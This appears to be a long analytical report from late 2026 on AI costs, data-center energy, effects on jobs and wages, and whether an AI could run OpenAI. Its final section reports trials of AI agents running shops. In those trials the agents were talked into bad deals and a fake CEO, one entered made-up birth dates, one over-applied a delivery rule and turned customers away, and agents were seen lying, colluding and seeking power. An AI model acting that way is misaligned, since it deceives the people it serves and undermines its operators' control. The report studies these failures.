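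Lower prices did not end the rationing. In October, Apple cut some engineers' daily allowance from $300 to $200, according to *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026). The $200 allowance still comes to $4,200 over 21 working days, almost three times Uber's monthly cap. The cut may also have been milder than it looks, because token prices had fallen. $300 bought about 220 billing runs at Sol's launch price, and $200 buys about 194 at the August price. If the models Apple's engineers use became cheaper at a similar rate, the one-third cut in their allowance reduced the number of tokens they could buy by only about an eighth.

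Automatically sending queries to cheaper models cut AT&T's costs for advanced AI tasks by up to 56%, Blake reported. The company wants open-source models to handle 60% to 70% of the work, up from 40%. Such routing can make AI cheaper relative to labor even if no model's price changes, provided the cheaper models don't fail more often.

It isn't clear whether budgets had recovered by December, because there seem to be no public figures that follow the same companies from the spring boom to the end of the year. The Apple cut suggests that at least some large companies were still tightening budgets in the autumn, but a company's total spending can grow despite a limit per employee if more employees start to use AI. SemiAnalysis concluded that companies were controlling their budgets but still wanted AI, though it did its interviews around the middle of the year.

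The caps are weak evidence against Altman. A company that stops paying at $1,500 has judged tokens worth buying up to that amount, though it presumably doubts that more would be worth the money.

### Data-center electricity

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. The agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their consumption grew by 17% that year, while total world electricity demand grew by 3%. Consumption by AI-focused data centers grew by 50%.

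The IEA also found that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If that happened while AI data centers used 1.5 times as much electricity, they did the equivalent of 15 times as many tasks. The number of users only tripled, so each user would account for about five times as many tasks. This is a rough calculation, partly because the same data centers also train models, but it fits the shift from chat to agents.

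Short chat answers add little to data centers' electricity use. The IEA calculates that if an AI text answer replaced every conventional internet search, those answers would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use now.

In April, the IEA projected that data centers would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. A chart in its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) shows consumption tripling at AI data centers and rising 40% at conventional ones. Combined with the totals, those rates imply that AI data centers' use will rise from about 170 TWh to 510 TWh and account for nearly three quarters of the growth. Tripling in five years means growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. The IEA expects shortages of chips, gas turbines and grid connections to slow construction in the near term, so the projection partly reflects how fast companies can build.

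The IEA's newest outlook, from November 2026, is slightly higher. It projects that data centers will use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 under the Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on governments' existing and announced policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Carbon dioxide emissions from data centers would rise by 70% over the same period, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). If electricity use doubles while emissions rise by 70%, emissions per kilowatt-hour fall by about 15%, which offsets only a small part of the growth.

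Altman expects token use to grow far more. He said that OpenAI's top user once used 100,000 tokens a month, and that this is now the average for every person in the world. By the same pattern, he expects the average to reach 100 billion tokens a month. At the billing run's energy per token, that would take about 10 kilowatts per person around the clock, as much as 100 human bodies use. Eight billion people would need about 720,000 TWh a year, about 23 times the world electricity total that the IEA's figures imply for 2030. Even if energy per token halved every year for six and a half years, they would need about a quarter of that total.

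### Nuclear, wind and solar power

In New Delhi, Altman responded to concern about AI's total energy use by calling for a fast move to nuclear, wind or solar power, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

Five months earlier, energy experts had told Fortune (2025) that nuclear power would arrive too late for OpenAI's immediate plans. Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, thought that less than one gigawatt of new nuclear power could reach the grid before 2030, while OpenAI's projects called for 10 to 17. Drawing 17 gigawatts all year would use about 150 TWh, nearly a third of what all data centers used in 2025. Chien expected wind, solar, natural gas and new kinds of storage to meet most of the demand. Fengqi You, an energy-systems researcher at Cornell University, thought nuclear power might be unavoidable in the long run but saw little spare capacity of any kind in the short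 term.

Technology companies are investing in the sources Altman named. They signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA. Their conditional agreements to buy power from small nuclear reactors grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 by April 2026. These agreements give developers likely customers, but the developers still have to get permits and build the reactors.

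American developers that face long waits for a grid connection are planning gas plants on their own sites. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power could supply data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, though only about a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building by April. Kitson reported that the IEA expects renewables to meet about 70% of data centers' electricity needs in the European Union by 2030, and natural gas to meet about 60% in the United States. In China, coal will provide nearly half of the power for AI data centers.

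## What happens to jobs and wages where AI is cheaper?

Employers have little reason to pay a person more than AI would cost to do the same task. If AI can do only part of a job, demand for the remaining work can rise, and pay may rise too. By late 2026, call centers were employing fewer people worldwide, and young Americans were doing worse in the occupations most exposed to AI, but there was no sign of mass unemployment. Economists disagree much more about what would happen if AI could do every job.

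### Altman on labor and capital

At a Washington summit held by the investment company BlackRock on 11 March 2026, Altman said that capitalism has depended on "somewhat of a power balance between labor and capital", and that this changes if "it's hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU". Workers can bargain because an employer loses output when they leave, but an employer who can rent a chip to do the same work loses much less.

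Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, presented Altman's line "I don't think anyone knows what to do" as his response to the shift in the balance between labor and capital. In Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, the line came first, in answer to a broader question about whether society was thinking about AI's challenges in the right way. Altman then gave labor and capital as one example from "a list of 10 things". He added that he was not "a long-term jobs doomer" but expected a painful adjustment over the next few years.

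By August he was putting more weight on how slowly that adjustment was going. He told the interviewer David Senra that when GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had expected AI to upend the software industry quickly, but had been wrong about the speed (Huxiu, *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度*, 2026). Companies kept buying from the same suppliers, and people kept working in familiar ways. He admitted that he still sorted his own email and to-do lists by hand, although Codex could do much of it. He also said in a 2026 interview at Stanford that he had become less pessimistic about jobs in the short term (李佳, *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则*, 2026).

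This was partly a change of emphasis. In February he had already told The Indian Express that change would be slower than some in the AI industry predicted, because "societies always have more inertia" (NE Herald, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs*, 2026). He also said then that the change would eventually be huge. Slower change gives workers more time, but it doesn't reduce what they cost relative to AI.

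### How AI's cost limits a wage

Suppose a person at a call center resolves 12 customer queries an hour and earns $15, or $1.25 per query. An AI system resolves 60 an hour and costs $30 an hour to run, including checking and the repair of mistakes, or 50 cents per query. An employer who can use either will pay a person at most $6 an hour:

highest wage for the task = AI's cost per accepted result × results a person produces per hour

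If AI's cost halves, the limit falls to $3. But the limit applies only to this task, so someone who can earn $14 elsewhere will leave rather than accept $6, and a minimum-wage law may forbid the employer to offer it. The call center then has fewer jobs, with little change in the pay of those who remain.

The outcome is less certain if AI does only part of a job. Suppose a programmer paid $60 an hour takes ten hours to build a software feature and spends half that time writing code. If AI writes the code for $20, the feature costs $320 instead of $600 and needs only five hours of the programmer's time. If the company passes on the whole saving and customers order more than twice as many features, it needs more programmers. Since the price has fallen by 47%, this requires each 1% cut to raise demand by more than about 1.1%. If demand rises less than that, the company needs fewer programmers.

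A 2025 study found that AI assistance helped customer support workers resolve 15% more issues per hour, with larger gains for the less experienced, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). At that rate, a company would need 13% fewer workers to resolve the same number of issues, but it would need just as many workers as before if cheaper support brought in 15% more issues.

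### What comparative advantage can and can't do

The AI system in the call-center example is five times as fast as a person. It may still make sense to have people answer the queries if machines are scarce and could be used for more valuable work.

Suppose the same machine could do drug research worth $300 an hour. Each hour it spent answering 60 queries would then cost $300 of research, or $5 per query. A person who answers 12 queries an hour, and whose research would be worth only $3 an hour, gives up 25 cents per query. The person gives up less per query and so has a comparative advantage in answering them, even though the machine is better at both jobs. The most an employer would pay the person rises from $6 to $60 an hour, because those 12 queries free the machine to do $60 of research.

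Suppose companies build so many data centers that another machine-hour of research is worth only $30. The person's research also loses nine tenths of its value, so the comparative advantage is unchanged, but the limit on the wage is back to $6. If food and housing cost $10 per working hour, the person can have a job and still not earn enough to live on. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) makes this point against people who expect comparative advantage to protect workers. The principle shows that both sides gain from trade, but the worker's gain may be too small to live on.

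A lot therefore depends on how long computing stays scarce. At Stanford, Altman predicted a lasting shortage because people use more AI whenever it gets better or cheaper, but supply is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million of the most advanced agents at once. Agents can work around the clock. If each did as much in an hour as a person, they would match 140 to 720 million people working 40-hour weeks, compared with about 160 million workers in the United States.

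Epoch AI also found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the $60 limit in the example would fall to less than $5 in a year, unless new demand pushed up the price of computing.

### If AI could do every job

The economist Pascual Restrepo extends this reasoning to a whole economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do any work if given enough computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which people value but which growth doesn't depend on. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. In his model, companies eventually automate all bottleneck work. If all work is a bottleneck, total output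 becomes

output = A × (computing by machines + computing needed to replace all human workers)

where A is the output from one unit of computing. Each worker earns A times the computing it would take to replace that worker. The machines' part keeps growing while the human part stays fixed, so wages stop rising and labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. Supplementary work doesn't provide an escape, because companies would automate it too if it paid more than the computing would cost.

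Restrepo's figures suggest that this point is still far off. He puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁵ or more. Eight billion brains would then perform at least 8,000 times as many operations as all computers combined. But this comparison probably exaggerates how hard people are to replace, since language models already write a word with far fewer operations than a brain uses to say one.

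Restrepo also argues that AGI can't push total wages below their level before AI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as they used to. If they would produce more there than they add to the AI economy, a competitive market would already have moved them there. This assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone also needs land or energy that AI companies want, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of both.

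Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, call the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and workers could lose what they have gained from that. Owners of AI companies might also gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work is worth. The supply of computing may also not keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Annual improvement in ordinary processors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, though the parallel chips that run AI have kept improving for longer.

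Other critics doubt that AI will take over all essential work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential physical task stays impossible to automate, human labor is still needed however much computing there is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking the machines' work as the bottleneck. That fits OpenAI's *GDPval* results, in which human review limited the saving even for a model that never failed. But an AI that could do any work could also check it, so these objections apply to Restrepo's premise, not to the conclusions he draws from it.

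### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are more concerned with the path to full automation. In their model, production needs many tasks that depend on one another, and technology automates the simplest first. Automation lets each worker produce more, but it also pushes people into the shrinking set of tasks that machines can't do. Investment in more machines raises wages by making human work scarce again. Labor stays scarce as long as

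share of tasks automated < capital ÷ (capital + labor)

The model starts with 61% of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labor. Without further investment, labor would stop being scarce once automation reached 82% of tasks. Beyond that point, there aren't enough machines for all the automated tasks, so people do some of them too, and a unit of labor earns the same as a unit of capital. With these settings, the wage falls from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, a loss of 64%.

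Their simulations show how much the speed of automation matters:

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| 1% of the remaining tasks automated each year | Wages rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Full automation in 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation, then slow progress | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

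This is consistent with Restrepo's result that total wages can't fall below their level before AI, because 0.5 is also what workers in Korinek and Suh's model would earn if machines could do no tasks at all. In both models, full automation leaves workers no worse off than they would be without machines. But people today earn much more than they would without machines, so they could still lose most of their wages. This is why Thompson and colleagues' objection to Restrepo's starting point is important.

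The collapse depends on two assumptions that could easily be wrong. Companies in the model adopt automation as soon as it is profitable, whereas Altman found that they keep their old habits for years. The main simulations also hold general productivity fixed. When Korinek and Suh let AI speed up research, wages and the returns to capital both benefit. They also find that if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. But if production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, workers do worse, and wages peak after about ten years even in the slow scenario.

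### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Barnett's argument depends on fixed resources of this kind. He starts from a standard formula in which output depends on technology (A), labor (L), capital (K) and land (W):

output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

The model calculates output by multiplying labor, capital and land, each raised to an exponent. The exponents add up to 1, and the wage is the extra output from one more worker. AGI acts like an enormous increase in labor. Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, and AI increases the supply of labor 100-fold. If capital and land stay the same, wages fall by 84%. If capital also grows 100-fold, wages still fall by 37%, because there is no more land than before.

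When only people do the work, hunger eventually limits the supply of labor and stops wages from falling further. AI needs electricity instead of food, so it could keep working at wages too low to feed a person. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

Better technology could prevent this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. In the example with 100 times as much labor and capital, a 58% rise in productivity would keep wages level. Barnett accepts that innovation may keep wages up for many years, but argues that it must eventually hit physical limits. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years. That is a good reason to doubt that wages can rise forever, but it is weak evidence about the next 20 years. His nearer-term forecast depends more on AI spreading faster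 than companies can build factories, railways and other physical capital.

Low wages also don't have to mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also have other income, such as returns on investments. But such income helps only people who own assets or receive a share from those who do.

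### Call centers

Call centers are a good place to look for early effects, because AI can already handle many customer queries from start to finish. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show a year-over-year decline.

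The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-center employment moved in line with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other white-collar employment kept growing. A general slowdown would probably have affected both, so this is fairly good evidence of a problem specific to call centers, though it doesn't prove that AI is the cause.

Many of the workers who changed jobs didn't find better ones. In the middle-income countries, half went into other customer-service, sales or office roles, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success (helping clients get value from a product), or software and data, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%.

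Employment in the Philippines seems to contradict this. The Straits Times, citing industry figures, reported that the country's contact-center and business-process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. That is an increase of about 3.7%. HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) contrasts this growth with Altman's claim that customer support would be "totally gone".

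Both sets of figures can be right. The Philippine total includes back-office work as well as calls, and it covers 2025, while Revelio Labs' data continue into 2026. Companies may also have moved work from expensive countries to cheaper ones. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that AI may be making this easier by lowering language barriers. An earlier study found that automatic translation on eBay raised exports by 17.5%. If the same is happening in customer support, AI could lead companies to cut jobs in the United States and add them in Manila. Even so, the Philippine industry has lowered its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million, though the original target would have required growth of 9.6% a year.

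### Young workers

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used its records for millions of workers through June 2026 to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of their work AI could do. It found no widespread job loss across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in more exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

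This doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs to AI. If employment in the less exposed group had grown by 10%, a 19% gap would mean a fall of about 11% in the exposed group. Most of the gap comes from weaker hiring, not layoffs, according to *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026). The gap has grown from about 15% in July 2025.

The November 2025 edition of the study found that the changes came mainly through employment, not pay, and mostly in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it. The wage limit would predict this if workers can refuse low pay. However, the 2026 edition gives several reasons for caution, which 冷眸 summarizes. The gap narrows after allowing for education, part of the trend began before generative AI was widely used, and some national surveys show a smaller gap. The result also depends more on which statistical model the researchers use once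 they account for each company's overall hiring.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined whether unemployment rose among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, using the monthly government survey that supplies the official US unemployment rate. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees, before and during that summer. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't rise significantly relative to either group, even when the researchers included people who wanted a job but didn't meet the official definition of unemployed.

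The two studies measure different things. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts toward the gap in the payroll study, but not as unemployed. The survey also reaches relatively few recent graduates each month, so it could miss a moderate effect.

The broader evidence is mixed. In June 2026, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment, and the International Labour Organization concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited, The Straits Times reported. Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, found slower job growth since late 2022 in industries more exposed to AI, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States, according to NewsWay's *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다* (2026). ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so the start of that slowdown probably had other causes. In September, the economist Guy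 Berger saw growing evidence that the American labor market was regaining momentum (*High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, 2026), which makes a large national loss of jobs so far unlikely.

### Jobs lost to AI and jobs cut to pay for it

A company that blames AI for layoffs may mean that AI now does the work, or that the company needs the money to pay for AI. The company in the previous section had ten programmers who cost $2 million a year and agents that used $3 million of tokens. If it dismisses five programmers because the agents do their work, AI has replaced them. But if it dismisses them because it can afford only $4 million in total, their salaries are going toward tokens, and the other five programmers may have to do their work or leave it undone. Layoffs for the second reason don't show that AI is cheaper than a person for the same job, and the company might rehire if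 tokens got cheaper.

Some layoffs may have nothing to do with AI. At the BlackRock summit, Altman said that almost every company making layoffs was blaming AI, "whether or not it really is about AI". Lichtenberg reported that Altman had earlier called this "AI washing". OpenAI has an interest in Altman's explanation, since it makes AI look less harmful to workers.

Company announcements rarely let outsiders tell these cases apart. The call-center operator TP aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through a program that combines AI with other cost cuts, according to Revelio Labs. Some jobs also disappear without a formal layoff at the company adopting AI. HCAMag reported that Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut hundreds of jobs by scaling back an arrangement with offshore contractors after introducing AI. Payroll data don't depend on companies' statements, but a company that stops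 hiring graduates to pay for AI tokens looks the same in the data as one whose AI does the graduates' work.

### Who would receive the gains?

At the summit, Altman's main answer to the risk of unequal access was to "flood the market" with AI. He warned that if computing stayed scarce, its price would rise and it would go mostly to rich people. Cheap AI would help people as customers, but it would also lower the cap on wages for anyone who competes directly with it, so abundance alone doesn't restore the balance between labor and capital.

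Restrepo suggests either paying everyone a universal income or treating computing as a public resource and sharing its returns. Both would give people an income that doesn't depend on their wages. Both would need a new source of revenue, because the current tax system relies on people earning money from work, as Korinek pointed out in a talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. In Korinek and Suh's model, slowing automation can bring workers significant gains, but society gives up a growing share of its output.

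In March 2026, OpenAI's foundation pledged $1 billion to soften some of the job losses it expects from AI, according to an Associated Press headline in Fortune. That amount is small by comparison and would come to about $6 each if divided among all American workers.

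## Could an AI run OpenAI better than Altman, and should it then do so?

There is no good evidence yet that an AI could run OpenAI better than Altman. The AI agents that ran small businesses in 2025 and 2026 mostly lost money, and people had to fix some of their mistakes. These agents are improving fast, so one could outperform human chief executives within a few years. Better performance alone wouldn't justify putting it in charge, because OpenAI's human directors would also need a way to tell that the AI was better, and to remove it if they were wrong.

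### What Altman said, and when

Altman discussed the idea at length on 17 October 2025, when the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him in front of a conference audience. Conversations with Tyler released the recording in early November as *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), so news articles usually date the remark to November. Altman said it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not "the first big company run by an AI CEO". When Cowen suggested that he meant only parts of the company, such as the finance department, Altman answered that eventually it should be "the whole thing".

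Altman called this a thought experiment, in which he imagines what would have to happen for an AI to run OpenAI much better than he does, then works backward to find the obstacles. He said that such an AI "clearly will happen someday" but gave no date. He guessed that AI would mostly run a sizable division of OpenAI in "some small single-digit number of years".

Cowen objected that a chief executive's public role is becoming more important. Altman replied that he could stay on as the public face while the AI made the decisions. He added, in a caveat the headlines mostly left out, that people trust other people far more than they trust an AI, "even if they shouldn't, even if that's irrational". For that reason, he said, society and OpenAI's own staff might take much longer to accept an AI in charge than it takes to develop the technology.

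Two of his other answers that day suggest he thought this was still far off. When Cowen asked how OpenAI learns what it needs to know about countries such as Saudi Arabia, Altman said that it brings in human experts and that he didn't expect GPT-6 to replace them. He also said OpenAI was "very far" from having AI agents handle most of its internal messages, though he suspected this was only because nobody there had tried.

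Altman's claim that an AI should be allowed to take over OpenAI comes from a profile by Richard Nieva, who interviewed him twice at the company's offices, according to Stellar Moments' *Is OpenAI Moving Too Fast?* (2026). Forbes published the profile online on 3 February 2026 as *Sam Altman Explains Our AI Future* (2026). The next day, *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (Agarwal, 2026) summarized Altman's reasoning that if the goal is to build AI that can run companies, OpenAI should be no exception. "I would never stand in the way of that," Altman said, adding that he should be "the most willing" to do it.

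In a speech in New Delhi on 19 February, Altman said that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, would "at some point on its development curve" be a better chief executive of a major company than any human, "certainly me". Angelo reported that he said early versions might be only a couple of years away. According to Outlook Business, he acknowledged in the same speech that these projections could be wrong.

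Altman does not seem to have repeated the idea in a March 2026 interview. A March date for it probably comes from Nieva's Forbes profile, *The Alchemist of AI* (2026), which ran in print in the February/March issue.

In July, Altman said on the podcast Invest Like the Best that people "don't really want an AI CEO" because they want to know which person is responsible for a company's decisions. This is only partly the reversal that The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* describes, since he had predicted public resistance from the start. But in October he had said the preference for people might be irrational, and in July he gave a rational reason for it. He also said in July that AIs "seem to really deeply struggle with" a kind of judgment that people are very good at, whereas in October he had thought AI might soon be "pretty good" at most decisions.

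### AI in charge of small businesses

Nobody appears to have put an AI in charge of a large company. The closest evidence comes from small businesses, most of which involve Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents. Usually, a model is given a budget and told to make a profit, and it chooses the products, prices and suppliers, while people stack the shelves and serve the coffee. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, where agents made all the business decisions and could pay Andon Labs to restock the machines.

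The best-documented trial is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. The agent, Claudius, could research products on the web, chat with customers on Slack and change prices in the checkout system, according to The Decoder. It lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost.

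Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports much better results in a second phase, after Anthropic switched to newer models and gave the agent, Claudius, better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it could collect payment before placing an order. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it made an offer. Anthropic did not say whether the profits accounted for the cost of running the models, and its staff still gave the models "a great deal of human support".

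AI managers do better in simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, with daily fees, unreliable supplies and suppliers who try to exploit it. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of about $8,000 over five one-year runs. But a model may detect that it is in a simulation, and real customers are harder to find than simulated ones.

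In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a real store, Andon Market, in San Francisco. It gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna predicted that it could do so within three months, which the founders rightly thought unlikely. In September, the news site SFGate found the store without customers and losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

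A café in Stockholm did little better. Andon Labs gave Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 in about four weeks. Some of that spending was the one-time cost of opening. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* puts Gemini's loss at $6,000 before a GPT model replaced it.

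The new model did not make the café profitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens alone cost at least as much as the café took in. If each purchase came to $8, that would be under $80 a day, compared with about $200 a day in the first month, when the novelty probably drew people in. An AI manager can be too expensive for a business this small, even before counting the baristas' wages.

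The newest trial used the strongest public models and allowed no human help. On 30 November, Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
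| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The total loss was $2,742, excluding the cost of running the models. Fable sold permit reports to builders and same-day funeral programs to families. It turned 1.7% of its ad clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

Most human founders given only three days would probably have lost money too. None of the real shops seems to have been matched with a similar shop run by a person, so the losses don't show that a person would have done better with the same location and budget. The trials do show that AI can now set up a working business. Mona arranged the café's electricity, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating, and Fable found paying customers within three days.

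### How the AI managers went wrong

Many of the mistakes came from poor memory. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that earlier orders had dropped out of the text available to the model. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna sought to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but the agent had forgotten the policy it had written.

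The agents were also too eager to please, which Anthropic attributes to their training as helpful assistants. To make Claudius stricter, Anthropic gave it an AI boss called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. This is the most direct trial so far of an AI as chief executive, and it went badly. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which cost the business more per item than discounts. It approved nearly 90% of requests for lenient treatment. The two agents also spent hours on some nights chatting about "eternal transcendence".

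Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive, Cash. Both agents ran on the same model, so Cash shared Claudius's blind spots. A company that used copies of one model as its chief executive, finance department and auditors would have the same problem.

Some customers took advantage of the agents. While staff were choosing a name for the AI chief executive, one Anthropic employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that a staff member called Mihir was now chief executive. The organizers had to retake control. According to Slashdot, Wall Street Journal reporters testing a similar machine talked it into giving away all its stock, and it went bankrupt.

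The agents also made legal mistakes. Claudius offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Cash was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 American law forbids.

The models of late 2026 make different mistakes. Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable refused to. Astra asked for human help 21 times although none was available, and interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned customers away. ZenML's summary of Andon Labs' work also lists lying, collusion and attempts to gain power among the agents' behaviors, which would be more worrying in a chief executive than buying too many gloves.

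### How far a café resembles OpenAI

The chief executive of a large company mostly chooses other executives, divides money among projects, negotiates with partners and settles disputes that nobody below could settle. Other staff order supplies such as napkins, and specialists check the contracts and would have caught the onion deal. An AI might find parts of the job easier at OpenAI than in a café, because thousands of skilled people would correct its small mistakes. It could also read far more of the company's reports than any person can.

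Other weaknesses would matter more at OpenAI. A manager who can be talked into a bad price on a tungsten cube loses a few dollars, but the same weakness could cost billions in a negotiation over data centers, where the other side would also be far more determined than office pranksters.

AI's successes elsewhere are a reason not to extrapolate too much from the shops. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof a few days before SFGate described an empty Andon Market. AI probably does better at proofs because a computer can check them line by line, while running a shop gives slow and confusing feedback. A large company's biggest decisions may take years to prove right or wrong. METR's horizon of up to 27 hours also comes from tasks with checkable answers, so it is a poor guide to how well an AI would make such decisions.

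### Who can appoint OpenAI's chief executive?

OpenAI Group, a Delaware public benefit corporation, owns OpenAI's business. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law puts the company's affairs under the board's management or direction. Section 141(b) requires every director to be a "natural person", so an AI can't sit on the board.

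Section 142, which covers officers such as the chief executive, has no such requirement. It leaves their titles, duties and selection to the company's bylaws and board. But the section assumes that an officer is a person who can accept an office and resign from it, and the law doesn't treat software as a person. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009) that officers owe the company the same duties of care and loyalty as directors. Shareholders can sue over a breach, but a model has no money and can't be a defendant.

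The most realistic legal route is for a human to hold the title of chief executive and adopt the AI's decisions. At publicly traded companies, federal law also requires the chief executive to certify the financial reports personally, and knowingly making a false certification can lead to prison. A person who signs whatever the AI produces still carries that risk.

Altman can't appoint his own successor. The board of OpenAI Group chooses the chief executive, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints that board and can remove its members. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, the Foundation held about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, so the Foundation's control depends on its special right to appoint directors. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can also stop the release of a model. Altman can promise to "never stand in the way" of an AI chief executive,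 and he could resign and recommend one, but the directors would decide whether to appoint it.

### An adviser, a manager or a ruler

"Run by an AI" could describe three arrangements. An AI adviser makes recommendations, and a human chief executive decides. An AI manager sets budgets, starts projects and chooses staff without asking for approval each time, but human directors can overrule or replace it. An AI ruler makes the decisions, and nobody can remove it.

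Delaware law allows an AI to advise a company but not to control it. An AI manager might be possible if a human held the title and the board kept real control. The AI-run shops of 2026 worked this way. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) described Luna, the AI agent, as effectively the store's chief executive, and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reported that Luna handled hiring, stock and pricing. But *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reported that when Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late, humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

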